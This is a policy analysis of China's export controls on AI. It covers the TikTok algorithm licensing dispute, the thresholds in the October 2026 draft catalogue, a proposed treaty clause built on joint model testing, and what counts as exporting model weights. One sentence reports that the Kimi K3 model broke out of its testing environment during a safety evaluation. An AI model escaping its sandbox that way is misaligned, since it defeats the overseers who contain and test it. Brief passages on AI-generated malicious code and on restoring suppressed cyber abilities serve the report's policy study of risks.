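According to Han Kun, exporting a restricted technology from China required two rounds of approval. The exporter first applied to the commerce department of its province or, in ByteDance's case, of the city of Beijing. That department and its science counterpart had 30 working days to decide whether to issue a letter of intent. The exporter needed this letter, which was valid for three years, before it could begin substantive negotiations and sign a contract. It then submitted the signed contract for a second review, which took up to 15 working days and covered whether the contract was genuine. The contract took effect on the day the department issued the licence.

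Officials assessed the application against China's trade, industrial-export and technology policies, national security, and the country's foreign commitments. The last criterion suggests that officials could refuse a Catalogue licence because of a promise to other states about AI, perhaps even a non-binding one, without first changing the list. But none of the criteria comes with a test that an applicant could apply in advance.

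These steps suit the sale of a patent better than the sale of a company. The regulations do not specify whether a merger or investment that only partly involves restricted technology needs prior approval. Han Kun reports that companies commonly agreed on a deal first and then applied for approval to export the technology involved. ByteDance was already in talks when the list changed, but the rules, followed strictly, would have required it to get a letter of intent before talking seriously to any American buyer.

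### How the entries became attached to TikTok

On 29 August, the day after the revision, Xinhua quoted Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, as saying that the points on AI interfaces and on recommendation "may involve" ByteDance's technology. CSET's translator took the article as a sign that the leadership was moving towards blocking a sale of TikTok. He also noted that Xinhua had quoted an academic rather than an official, which left Beijing free to allow the sale.

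TikTok adjusts a user's feed each time they watch a video, follow an account or leave a comment. Feng, Qu and Lee wrote in the South China Morning Post (*China's new tech export restrictions further cloud US TikTok sale*) that TikTok and ByteDance's other products widely used both listed technologies. They also calculated that the approval process could still finish by 12 November, the date by which President Trump had ordered a sale. Bloomberg's *Beijing confirms it has the right to make or break TikTok* (2020) reported that on 3 September the Chinese government stressed its right to approve or block sales of technology abroad. Microsoft and Oracle were among the prospective buyers at the time.

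ByteDance announced on 24 September that it had applied to the Beijing commerce bureau, but accounts differ on what it had applied for. *ByteDance applies for tech export licence in China amid TikTok deal talks* (Goh, 2020) reported that it had applied for an export licence while rushing to complete a deal with Oracle and Walmart. *ByteDance seeks clarity on AI-related restrictions* (He, 2020), in the state-owned China Daily, reported that the company wanted to determine whether the new list applied to it. At MOFCOM's *Regular Press Conference of the Ministry of Commerce (September 24, 2020)* (2020), the spokesperson called it a licence application and said that the bureau would handle it according to law. If China Daily was right, ByteDance couldn't tell from the text whether it was covered, even though the entry seemed to describe its technology.

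Two full reviews starting on 24 September would have lasted until late November at the earliest, two weeks past Trump's deadline. The bureau could therefore make the deal late just by following its normal procedure.

The 2020 sale never closed, and neither MOFCOM nor the bureau published a refusal. It is hard to tell how much the listing contributed, because the American pressure also failed. According to Techzine's *TikTok finalizes US joint venture and avoids ban*, Trump's attempt to ban the app by emergency order failed in court. After that, ByteDance had much less reason to sell.

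### Two laws that pulled in opposite directions

The effect of the listing became clearer after April 2024, when the US Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless ByteDance gave up its American operations. The law also forbids any continuing "operational relationship" between the American app and its former owner, including "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm", as quoted in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion by the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.

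American law therefore barred ByteDance from continuing to run the algorithm with the new owner, while Chinese law barred it from handing the algorithm over without a licence. CBS News reported in December 2024 that the Chinese government had vowed to block a sale of the algorithm, so a buyer would have to rebuild it. TikTok and ByteDance told the American courts that a forced sale was "simply not possible: not commercially, not technologically, not legally". They had an interest in saying so because they were trying to overturn the statute, but the legal part of the claim was plausible, since the Catalogue still listed recommendation algorithms. The Supreme Court upheld the American law in January 2025.

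Trump, now in his second term, did not enforce the statute. *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), a court filing by opponents of the eventual deal, lists five postponements between January and September 2025. The statute allowed only one postponement, of up to 90 days, and only if binding agreements for a sale were already in place. The delays gave both governments time to bargain. In April, talks on spinning off the American business reportedly paused after Trump announced new tariffs. Profit's *China reaffirms TikTok deal must comply with Chinese law* quoted MOFCOM's objection to practices that "plunder by force" and its insistence that any deal comply with Chinese law.

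American and Chinese officials reached what they called a "basic framework consensus" in Madrid in mid-September. The Internet Governance Project (2025) describes TikTok as one of several bargaining points in those talks, alongside tariffs, semiconductors and rare earths. ByteDance and the investors signed in December, and on 22 January 2026 the new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, announced that the deal was complete.

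### Whether the algorithm was sold

As far as anyone outside the deal can tell, ByteDance kept TikTok's recommendation algorithm and licensed it to the joint venture, which is retraining it. The evidence for these three claims varies in quality.

Atlantic Council's *TikTok’s new ownership structure doesn’t solve security concerns for Americans* reports that, under a December 2025 memo by TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, ByteDance would keep the intellectual property and license it to the venture for a fee. The January announcement did not explicitly address who owned the algorithm, but Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) also reported that the venture would license it from ByteDance.

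According to ECNS's *TikTok inks joint venture deal for U.S. operations* (2026), a Chinese state-media report, TikTok's US joint venture will retrain, test and update the algorithm on American users' data inside Oracle's US cloud. Retraining here means adjusting an existing system with new data rather than building a new one. The Office of Legal Counsel wrote in July 2026 that the work was under way. It also concluded that ByteDance could no longer be called the developer of the app's current code, but it relied for its facts on a letter from the venture's general counsel.

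MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users*, note that the licence might forbid the venture to tamper with content controls that the Chinese government requires, and they want the venture to publish the terms. In *Tan v. Trump*, two American shareholders in rival companies and a former TikTok employee go further, arguing that a licence from ByteDance is the kind of cooperation that Congress forbade. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the case as ongoing (*Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*).

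ByteDance also kept 19.9 per cent of the venture, just under the 20 per cent at which the American statute treats a company as under foreign control. Its American subsidiaries still run advertising, marketing and online shopping. Gordon (2026) noted in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* that the result looked much like a plan ByteDance had proposed years before.

### What Beijing approved

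Chinese export law covers licences as well as sales, so it still applied to a deal that licensed the algorithm. If officials followed their own rules, ByteDance needed both a letter of intent and an export licence for the version of the deal that went ahead.

Beijing has not gone that far in public. In Madrid, Chinese officials called the deal a "win-win" and promised to review the transfers of technology and intellectual property, according to The Standard's *China says US TikTok deal a 'win-win', will review app's technology*. Three days later, MOFCOM's spokesperson repeated that the review would follow the law, Porylo reported in *China Will Review TikTok Licence According To Law*. In late December, the ministry still said only that it hoped for a solution that complied with Chinese law and balanced the interests involved.

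News of China's approval came from Washington. Trump thanked President Xi Jinping for "ultimately, approving the Deal", and a White House official told Reuters that both governments had signed off. The Chinese embassy did not immediately comment, according to the Reuters story carried by Korea JoongAng Daily, *TikTok seals deal for new U.S. joint venture to avoid ban* (2026). Techzine noted at the time that Beijing had given no official explanation.

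So there was a review, and almost certainly approval at the highest level. But when the deal closed, no licence, conditions or reasons had been published. The decision formally belonged to a municipal bureau with 30 working days to answer, but the two governments seem to have made it between them.

### What the listing achieved

The entry on recommendation algorithms is a single phrase followed by a few examples, but it appears to have given Beijing a veto over the most valuable part of a very large sale. Any buyer who wanted the algorithm needed China's consent, which Beijing could withhold by not responding. Without the entry, ByteDance could have sold the algorithm as a freely exportable technology and would only have had to register the contract. American courts, Trump's postponements and the tariff dispute also contributed to the delay, but the entry explains why the question of the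 algorithm always depended on Beijing.

That is encouraging for anyone who doubts that the Catalogue could restrain a Chinese AI company. ByteDance had strong commercial reasons to settle with Washington, and it still took its application to the commerce bureau. A similar entry for model weights would probably have a similar hold on a large, visible company negotiating a contract with a foreign buyer. (TikTok says nothing about a small developer that posts a file online.)

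The TikTok case is less encouraging as a model for the transfer clause. Under the clause, China would have to apply one rule to every recipient, but here its decision depended on its relations with one country. In September 2020, *ByteDance submits applications for tech export permit* (He, 2020) reported that experts saw the amended list as "a legitimate lever" for protecting companies and national security. A treaty would require giving up some choice over when to use that lever, and the case offers no evidence that China would do so.

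ByteDance's licence to the joint venture may well contain a ban on onward transfer like the one in the transfer clause, but neither MOFCOM nor the venture has made any such ban public. A third government that wanted to check would have to rely on press reports and a leaked memo.

### The case for ordinary licensing

Han Kun, writing three weeks after the revision, thought people were reading too much into it. The ministries had begun collecting comments on a new Catalogue in 2018, well before Trump's orders, and had consulted other departments, industry associations and academics. Han Kun called the revision "a long-planned project" and not an impulsive act. White & Case also traced the changes to the 2018 draft. It reported MOFCOM's explanation that the ministry wanted to regulate exports, make technology cooperation easier and protect the country's economic security. White & Case expected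 MOFCOM to shorten the list further.

Governments that license exports commonly keep individual decisions confidential because applications contain trade secrets. A short list entry with case-by-case review is also a normal way to control a technology that is hard to measure. Beijing did not abuse its licensing power in any obvious way. It seems to have used it only on the TikTok sale, an exceptional transaction that the US government was forcing on ByteDance, and it eventually allowed a version of the sale.

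A two-year consultation explains why there was a revision in 2020, but not why it came out during the sale talks or why Xinhua had an expert ready to connect it to ByteDance the next day. The 2018 draft would help settle the matter. If it already contained the recommendation item, the ministries were finishing routine work at a convenient time. If they added the item later, the revision looks much more like a response to the sale. White & Case does not say whether the draft contained it.

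## Setting thresholds for AI models: the October 2026 draft

The 2020 entry on recommendation algorithms had no numbers, so companies had to guess what it covered. In the October 2026 draft, MOFCOM and the science ministry set numerical thresholds for most of the new AI entries. Exporters and foreign governments can compare a model with these thresholds. The transfer clause adopted one of them, 10^26 FLOP, so the clause's value depends partly on whether the ministries chose that number well.

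### The 23 entries and their status

In Announcement 48, MOFCOM names the subjects covered, excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, and lists the entries in an annex marked as a draft for comment. Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts 6 prohibited and 17 restricted AI entries. The table below arranges them by subject, following Akin's summary.

| Subject | Prohibited | Restricted (licence needed) |
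|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" and offered as services | Models trained on "important data" and offered as services; core technology of models that reach one of three lines |
| AI agents | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Task planning, multi-agent work, tool use and strategic decision-making above set thresholds |
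| Cyber attack and defence | Generation of malicious code that can evade detection, above set thresholds | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities |
| Information processing | Systems that verify whether media are genuine, used against risks from cross-border transfers of Chinese data | Detection of AI-made media with at least 98% accuracy; hiding data in images and video; voiceprint recognition; translation of Chinese and minority languages |
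| Chips and clusters | None | Design of certain AI and memory chips; technology for linking more than 10,000 accelerators |

ChinaTalk sees the controls on frontier models, chip design and clusters mainly as protection for Chinese intellectual property, and those on training data, cyber capabilities and minority languages mainly as protection for the state. On that reading, only a few of the 23 entries deal with dangers that other governments share. The entries on large models and malicious code come closest to doing so, and an agreement would probably start with them.

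The ministries have not published a final version since comments closed in mid-November. On 1 December, *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), from the Korean law firm Yulchon, still treated the final scope as open. The ministries have no deadline. They began collecting comments for the 2020 revision in 2018, so a long wait would not be unusual.

Companies are already adjusting. The interim registration duty is in force, and a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed it, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). ChinaTalk expected developers to rush out large releases before the rules became final, because the draft does not cover technology that is already public. DeepSeek's publication of DeepInfer on 1 December fits that pattern, whatever the company's motive. DeepInfer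 is software for running models efficiently on Huawei chips, and the draft would restrict methods for speeding up models. Alibaba instead released its latest Qwen model without weights, Ding and Anderson reported in November in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

In July, MOFCOM discussed limits on foreign downloads of model weights with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), according to UDN's *中國也打算緊縮AI與晶片技術出口管制 限制海外下載「模型權重」* (2026), which retold a Financial Times report. Some technology companies replied that the stricter options would slow Chinese AI down. The October draft came with a promise of automatic licences for open-source work, so the companies seem to have had some influence. They may win more changes before the final version.

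### The core entry

The entry that matters most for the transfer clause restricts the "core technology" of a large model. According to ChinaTalk, this means the model's weights, key checkpoints, source code, architecture design, and methods for improving its training and making it run faster. Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during training. If the entry didn't cover them, a developer could send abroad a nearly finished copy of a model whose final version needs a licence.

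A model falls under the entry if it meets any one of three tests:

- its training took 10^26 or more floating-point operations;
- it has 2 trillion or more parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights;
- its capability has reached a "global leading level" (能力达到全球领先水平).

A note to the entry defines the global leading level as a place in the world's top ten. The ranking can come from "mainstream" testing organisations in China or abroad, or from large industrial platforms, though the note does not name any. It can cover overall performance, specialised abilities, global call volume (how much people use the model), safety, training efficiency "or others". Akin adds that the rank that counts is the one at the time of export.

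*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, described the parameter threshold as applying only to models that were also trained on important data. The law firms instead treat training on important data as a separate entry with its own exclusions, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns that a model that qualifies for those exclusions may still fall under the core entry. The difference is large because, under the Bloomberg reading, a 3-trillion-parameter model trained only on public text would need no licence.

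### Three models against the lines

The models in this table are invented, but each has a close real counterpart.

| Model | Training computation | Parameters | Best rank | Result under the core entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The popular model | 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the line | 1 trillion, half the line | Ninth in call volume | Licence needed, because of rank alone |
| The very large model | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 trillion | Outside every top ten | Licence needed, because of size alone |
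| The near miss | 9 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.9 trillion | Eleventh on every measure | No licence needed |

The popular model resembles Zhipu's GLM 5.3. In the week of 9 to 15 November it stood ninth in call volume on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國產品包攬全球AI大模型周調用量榜前四席* (2026). It handled 3.76 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. (GLM 5.3 is already an open-weight model, so the draft would leave its published weights alone. A similar model with private weights would need a licence.)

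The very large model is the size of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which Entrepreneur's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs* put at 2.8 trillion parameters. Once its size exceeds the threshold, its training computation and rank don't matter. If a developer has published the weights, the draft would still cover any training code and checkpoints the developer had kept private.

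By Epoch AI's estimates, the near-miss model would have used four and a half times as much training computation as any Chinese model released by October 2026, yet its developer could send the weights anywhere. In practice, a publicly available model with that much training would probably reach some top ten. But the ranking test depends on public evaluations, so a model that nobody outside the company has used has no rank. If the developer sold the weights privately to one foreign customer before launch, only the computation and parameter thresholds could apply, and this model is below both. A private sale of an untested model is one of the cases that matter most for an agreement on dangerous models.

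### The computation line

The advantage of the computation threshold is that a developer knows before training starts whether it will need a licence. But the ministries set the threshold far above the largest Chinese training runs so far.

The threshold applies to no model today, but it could apply to several companies' flagship models in a year or two. Global Times' *China's full-stack AI ecosystem matures* reported that the Chinese company Meituan finished training its LongCat-2.0 model in June 2026 on a cluster of 50,000 domestic accelerators. If each sustained 3 × 10^14 operations a second, which is an illustrative assumption, the cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 77 days.

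The more serious weakness is that a model doesn't need that much computation to be among the best in the world. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He also wrote that public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high. If estimates for Chinese models are also too high, Chinese developers are even further below the threshold than they appear to be. Outsiders may have better estimates for Chinese models, though, because Chinese companies publish more about how they build them.

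Scarce computing power also pushes developers to get more out of each operation. Global Times reported that at the launch of MiniMax's M4 model in December, the company's founder, Yan Junjie, called limited computing power the biggest constraint on the model and said a redesign had made the model 55 times as efficient overall as two months earlier. This is a company's figure for a whole system and can't be converted into training computation. But if developers keep making such efficiency gains, a fixed computation threshold will miss more capable models every year.

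### The parameter line

Some current models meet the parameter threshold. Citing Epoch AI, ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models since mid-2024 with at least 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai have models near or above 1 trillion, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to cross the threshold.

A size threshold suits Chinese models better than a computation threshold because developers build them as mixture-of-experts models, in which only a small part of the network works on any one request. China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview, for example, has 285 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them (6%) at a time. Training such a model takes far less computation than its total size would suggest, so a computation threshold makes it look weaker than it is.

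Parameters are also easy to verify. Anyone who holds the weights can count them, but can't determine from the weights how much computation was used to train the model. A foreign government that obtained a copy could check the exporter's parameter count in minutes.

But developers choose how many parameters a model has. ChinaTalk points out that a laboratory could deliberately stay just under 2 trillion, and a model with 1.9 trillion parameters is unlikely to be noticeably less capable than one with 2 trillion. A developer could also use a very large model in China to train a smaller one on its outputs, a common technique called distillation, and export only the smaller one, which would need a licence only if it ranked in a top ten.

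The 2-trillion-parameter threshold will also become outdated quickly. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, the Straits Times reported. Once such models are common, officials will have to raise the threshold or license many exports.

### The ranking test

Unlike the other two tests, the ranking test is based on what a model can do. It also adjusts automatically, since there is always a top ten. Both features would appeal to anyone who wants a threshold that keeps up with the technology.

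A rank based on call volume can be an unstable legal test. GLM 5.3 was ninth on OpenRouter in the week of 9 November, off the list a week later, and ninth again in the week of 23 November with 4.37 trillion tokens, up 27% on the week before (the later figures are from etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%* (2026)). That increase implies a volume of about 3.44 trillion tokens in the week it was off the list, only 9% below its level in the first week. Under such a test, a similar model with private weights would have needed a licence in the first week, not in the second, and again in the third. The two rounds of licence review under the technology regulations can take 45 working days, or nine weeks, so the rank might change several times before officials answered.

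Popularity is also a poor measure of capability, because cheap, fast models attract the most use. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash was eighth on OpenRouter in the same November week. That month it scored 36.40 on the general test of the Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE, about half the 73.62 of the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the Chinese models on SuperCLUE but fell out of OpenRouter's top ten in the same month.

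When rankings disagree, the draft covers more models, because a top-ten place on any one list is enough. It names five measures, so it could cover up to 50 different models even with only one ranking organisation per measure. SuperCLUE tested only 19 models and treated scores within a point of each other as ties, so more than half of the models it tested could count as being in the world's top ten.

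Call volume also cannot be used to assess a model before its release. Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November, and by the following week it was second in call volume, but an exporter who checked that measure the day before release would have found nothing to report. Under the interim rule, MOFCOM expects exporters to judge for themselves whether their technology falls within the list, as it stated in its question-and-answer text of 16 October. With no agreed ranking, two careful companies could reach opposite answers about the same model.

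Safety and training efficiency are odd criteria for an export control shared with treaty partners. A model that ranked tenth in the world for safety would need an export licence even if it were weak in every other respect. The choice makes sense if the ministries want to protect valuable Chinese know-how, which fits ChinaTalk's view that concern for intellectual property motivated this entry. A treaty partner worried about dangerous models would have no reason to copy these criteria.

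### Entries that depend on training data

The ministries propose to ban the export of large models that are trained on China's core data and provide services, and to require a licence if the training used important data. Under China's Data Security Law (2021), core data are data that concern national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests. Important data are a wider class, which the cyberspace regulator defines, according to The Straits Times, as information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked.

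The entry can cover a model even if its training data never leave China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives the example of a company that trains a model in China on important data and delivers only the weights to a foreign customer. The company must still check whether the entry covers the model. Officials presumably worry that the model could reveal data it absorbed in training.

The restriction on important data does not apply if the developer can show that the data are lawfully available to the public. It also does not apply if the developer can show that four conditions are all met: important data made up no more than 0.1% of the data it used, they did not substantially improve the model's ability to develop core technologies in the field concerned, the developer took the necessary security measures, and the model does not reproduce the important data in its answers. Core data have no such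 exclusion in the firm's summary.

If the near-miss model learned from 20 trillion tokens of text, the 0.1% limit would be 20 billion tokens. With 30 billion tokens from non-public important data, the share would be 0.15%, and the developer would need a licence even though the model is below every threshold in the core entry. The share depends on the unit, however. Video takes up far more storage than text, so the same collection might be under 0.1% when counted in documents and over it when counted in bytes. The developer might also use important data only in the final stage of training, when a small amount can change a model a great deal. This may be the reason for the condition about core technologies.

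How easily a company could exceed 0.1% depends on its industry. The Beijing municipal government's *数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）* (2025) lists data that companies in the city's free-trade zone may send abroad only after a security assessment. For the car industry, important data include images of the surroundings of military and government sites, traffic flows, the operation of charging networks, and street video that shows faces or number plates. A driving model trained mostly on street video could exceed the limit many times over, while a general chatbot trained on public web text would probably stay well below it.

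These entries extend China's data-security law and would not suit an agreement between states. Chinese officials decide which data count as important, and a foreign government can't inspect a training set to check what share of it is important data. China could keep these entries as national rules alongside a shared entry, as long as they only added to what the agreement required.

### The ban on malicious-code technology

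Akin describes the banned cyber technologies as AI-driven generation of malicious code, adaptive evasion of defences, and automatic variation of code to avoid detection. The ban covers only those that meet set thresholds and can attack critical information infrastructure, defence or core government systems, and no licence is available for them. AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, a related entry, only requires a licence because defenders also use it to find and repair flaws.

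The ban is simple to apply to a specialised hacking tool but harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because a model that writes good software can often write harmful software as well. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggests that one relevant factor may be whether the system is designed specially or mainly for a sensitive use. On that reading, the ban would not cover most general models. If ability alone counted, the ban might prevent the strongest Chinese models from being exported in any form, including as open weights.

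Developers seem to be preparing for the stricter reading. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of Hy4 before releasing it and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They present this as a response to the draft. Developers were also under other pressures, since Z.ai carried out its own security reviews before releasing GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft, and American companies had been restricting their most cyber-capable models for months.

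An agreement would need to close a gap in the ban. According to Akin, the public-domain exclusion applies to every AI entry, including the prohibited ones. A company that published a banned tool for the first time would break the rule, but once the tool was public, others could pass it on freely. That is tolerable for a translation system but much less so for software that attacks power grids. The ban also doesn't cover models already in circulation. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

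### The same number in American rules

The figure of 10^26 comes from the United States. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it, as did the Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on AI chips and model weights, often called the AI diffusion rule. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the transparency of advanced AI developers, also uses it. MOFCOM described the October additions as drawing on "international practice", but that sentence concerns export controls in general and does not mention the figure. Chinese officials had access to the diffusion rule in Chinese, since a MOFCOM website carries a translation by the think tank CCID, *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), with a note that the translators hoped it would help government departments.

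| | October 2026 draft | US rule of January 2025 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank | 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| What it applies to | Weights, checkpoints, source code, architecture and methods | Weights of closed models | Developers of such models |
| Main duty | Export licence | Export licence, with exceptions | Publish safety information and report serious incidents |
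| Published weights | Outside the control | Outside the control | Same duties as for closed models |
| Status in December 2026 | Draft | Revoked | In effect since January 2026 |

The American export rule was usefully narrower than the Chinese draft because it left out any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model. Its drafters saw little point in controlling a model when a better one was free to download. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved, without a new rule. The Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May 2025, and a new rule on chips formally revoked it in November 2026, as IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* reported.

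SB 53, by contrast, also counts the computation a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adapt a finished model through further training. Two governments could therefore both adopt a threshold of 10^26 operations and still disagree about whether a model with 8 × 10^25 operations of initial training and 3 × 10^25 of later training had crossed it.

The shared figure would also affect the two countries unequally. Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below 10^26 implies that some were not. In an agreement between Beijing and Washington, a threshold of 10^26 would cover a few American models and, on Epoch AI's estimates, no Chinese ones.

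### An entry that several states could apply

The weaknesses above suggest using the numerical thresholds to decide which models must be tested, and the test results to decide which models need a licence. Computation and size are easy to measure but predict danger poorly. A company whose model exceeded a threshold would only have to submit it for testing, so states could set the thresholds low. The following invented text would replace the 10^26 figure in the transfer clause.

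> 1. Before first transferring an AI model's weights outside a Party's territory, a developer shall submit the model for testing if its training took 10^25 or more floating-point operations or if it has 1 trillion or more parameters.
> 2. Training computation includes all later training, and the training of any earlier model from whose weights the developer began.
> 3. Each Party shall require an export licence for the weights, checkpoints and unpublished training code of any model that reaches the listed score on any test in the Annex.
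> 4. A Joint Testing Group, with one institute named by each Party, shall run the tests within 30 days and report the scores to all Parties.
> 5. The Group shall review the tests and scores every six months. A change takes effect after 60 days unless a Party objects. Until then the existing tests and scores apply.

All three models in the worked cases would go to the testers. The popular model would no longer need a licence just because it was popular, and the near miss would no longer be exempt just because it was unranked. Whether either needed a licence would depend on its scores. Paragraph 2 settles the difference over counting, but it does not deal with distillation, where a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs without starting from its weights. The parameter line would not help either, because a distilled model small enough to stay below both lines would go untested.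 The parties might want to lower the lines for models trained mostly on another model's output.

The Annex would set a fixed score for each test, such as the share of a set of realistic cyberattacks that a model completes. These scores would not change when a rival released a new model. Chinese officials have written such thresholds before, including the machine-translation score in the 2023 Catalogue. States would have to keep some test questions secret so that developers could not train on them. Tencent and Moonshot have suppressed cyber functions in their models, but anyone who has a model's weights can try to restore suppressed abilities through further training, so testers would also have to check whether this is possible.

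Paragraph 5 gives every party a veto over changes, and the existing scores stay in place until the parties agree. This stops any one party from loosening the agreement, but it could leave them all requiring licences for models that are no longer unusually capable. MOFCOM has promised to remove outdated technology from the Catalogue but has set no timetable. The parties could borrow the idea behind the 2025 American rule and let a score lapse once an open-weight model from a country outside the agreement had matched it for six months. They should not count models from their own developers, because a government could then remove a control by encouraging one of its companies to publish a model's weights.

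A joint testing group is a lot to ask, but it has some precedent. The draft already accepts rankings by foreign testing organisations as grounds for a Chinese licence requirement. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested Kimi K3, and Ding and Anderson report that the model broke out of its testing environment. Testing unreleased models would be harder, because the developer would have to let the Group's institutes run weights it had not shared with anyone. The Chinese institute could run the tests in China for the Group, with the other institutes supplying some of the questions.

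MOFCOM and the science ministry could put most of this into a restricted Catalogue entry. The testing duty in paragraph 1 is harder to include because a Catalogue entry defines a technology and does not order anyone to submit it for testing. The ministries could instead require a test report for any export above the two numerical thresholds. The six-monthly changes would also be much more frequent than the Catalogue's usual revisions. If the entry referred to scores that MOFCOM published separately, MOFCOM could update them by notice without revising the Catalogue.

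## Deciding what counts as exporting an AI model

A developer needs a licence only to export a model, even one that exceeds every threshold in the October draft. It is easy to tell when a shipment of magnets is exported, but a developer can let foreigners use a model in half a dozen ways, and only some of them involve the full weights leaving China. The Export Control Law and the Catalogue also define export differently, so the same act can count as export under one but not the other.

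### Two definitions of export

Article 2 of the Export Control Law contains a border rule and a nationality rule. Under the border rule, moving a controlled item from Chinese territory to overseas is an export. Under the nationality rule, a Chinese citizen, company or other body also exports a controlled item by providing it to a foreign person or organisation.

The law firm Pillsbury (2020) likened the nationality rule to the American "deemed export", under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. The firm warned that the Chinese rule could affect what Chinese and foreign employees of the same company tell each other, and thought it might also cover transfers that Chinese citizens make outside China. Canada's Trade Commissioner Service is more definite, telling companies in *Understanding China's Export Control Law* that the law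 applies to such transfers anywhere in the world.

The Catalogue's only test for an export is whether technology crosses the border. When reporters asked in October which ways of taking a model abroad would count, MOFCOM's spokesperson said the core question was whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it (full text in ITHome 2026). The table applies both definitions to the weights of one large model, assuming that each system covers them.

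| Act | Export Control Law | The Catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| A developer in Hangzhou sends the weights to a company in Germany | Export | Export |
| The developer gives the weights to a German engineer in its Hangzhou office | Export, because a Chinese company is supplying a foreigner | Probably not, until the weights leave the mainland |
| The developer trains the model in Singapore and gives the weights to a Malaysian company | Probably an export, for the same reason | Probably not, because nothing has left China |
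| A German company sends questions to the model, which runs in Hangzhou | Only if MOFCOM also listed the service | Not an export |

For the case in the table's last row, MOFCOM could list model access as a controlled service, because the Export Control Law also covers services. The nationality rule also narrows the Hong Kong gap, because a mainland company that transfers weights to a German buyer from its Hong Kong office is still a Chinese company supplying a foreigner.

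MOFCOM's fullest definition of export is in its Announcement 62 of 2025, which is about rare-earth technology rather than AI. It covers providing the technology to foreigners inside or outside China "by any means", and its examples include licensing, investment, gifts, exhibitions, teaching, joint research, employment and consulting. To share the technology with a foreigner in China, an exporter has to submit the recipient's passport and disclose their past countries of residence and any links to military institutions. If the recipient then travels to a third country while the licence is valid, the exporter must apply again.

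China's October 2025 announcement of rare-earth controls is a useful model for AI, but Beijing has little experience applying it. It paused the controls that November after a summit with President Trump, and Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that the pause now runs to 10 January 2027.

### One model, six routes

Suppose the Hangzhou developer's model has 2.4 trillion parameters, above the draft's size threshold. MOFCOM's October answers and the announcement would treat the ways of sharing it as follows.

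| Route | What the foreign side receives | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Access through an app, a website, hosted software or an API (a connection that lets other programs send requests) | The model's answers | Outside the controls |
| A lightweight version on the user's own device | The weights of a reduced model | Outside the controls |
| Deployment on a foreign customer's servers | The full weights | Licence |
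| Deployment on the developer's own overseas cloud | The model's answers, from weights that are now abroad | Automatic licence, if the risk is relatively controllable |
| First open-weight release | The full weights, for anyone | Automatic licence |
| Passing on weights that are already public | The full weights | Outside the controls |

Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains that hosted access does not count as exporting a model because the customer never receives the weights, the source code or the ability to run the model independently. The exclusion does not cover model files or controlled technical documents that the developer supplies with the service.

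Delivering weights to a customer abroad counts as an export even if the developer keeps all the intellectual property, because a licence counts as an export, as it did for TikTok. Copying the weights to the developer's own data centre in Frankfurt is also an export. Two chatbots that look identical to a German user can therefore fall under different rules, depending on where the weights are. The National Law Review (2026) advises companies to document what they actually transfer and not to rely on calling the arrangement a service.

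It is unclear what counts as a developer's "own" cloud. The Straits Times reported that Z.ai sells its models through Amazon Web Services, which an American company owns. The automatic licence, read literally, would not cover this. MOFCOM might still accept it, since its answer gives the developer's own cloud as one example of a situation where the risk is relatively controllable.

The "lightweight" route is just as vague. Developers can compress a large model to run on a user's phone or laptop, which then holds the compressed weights, but MOFCOM has not defined how small such a model must be. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies not to assume that calling a product an on-device model makes it qualify.

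The first open-weight release of a restricted model still needs a licence, though an automatic one. People may pass the weights on freely only after that licensed release. MOFCOM has not yet published the procedure or conditions for the automatic licence.

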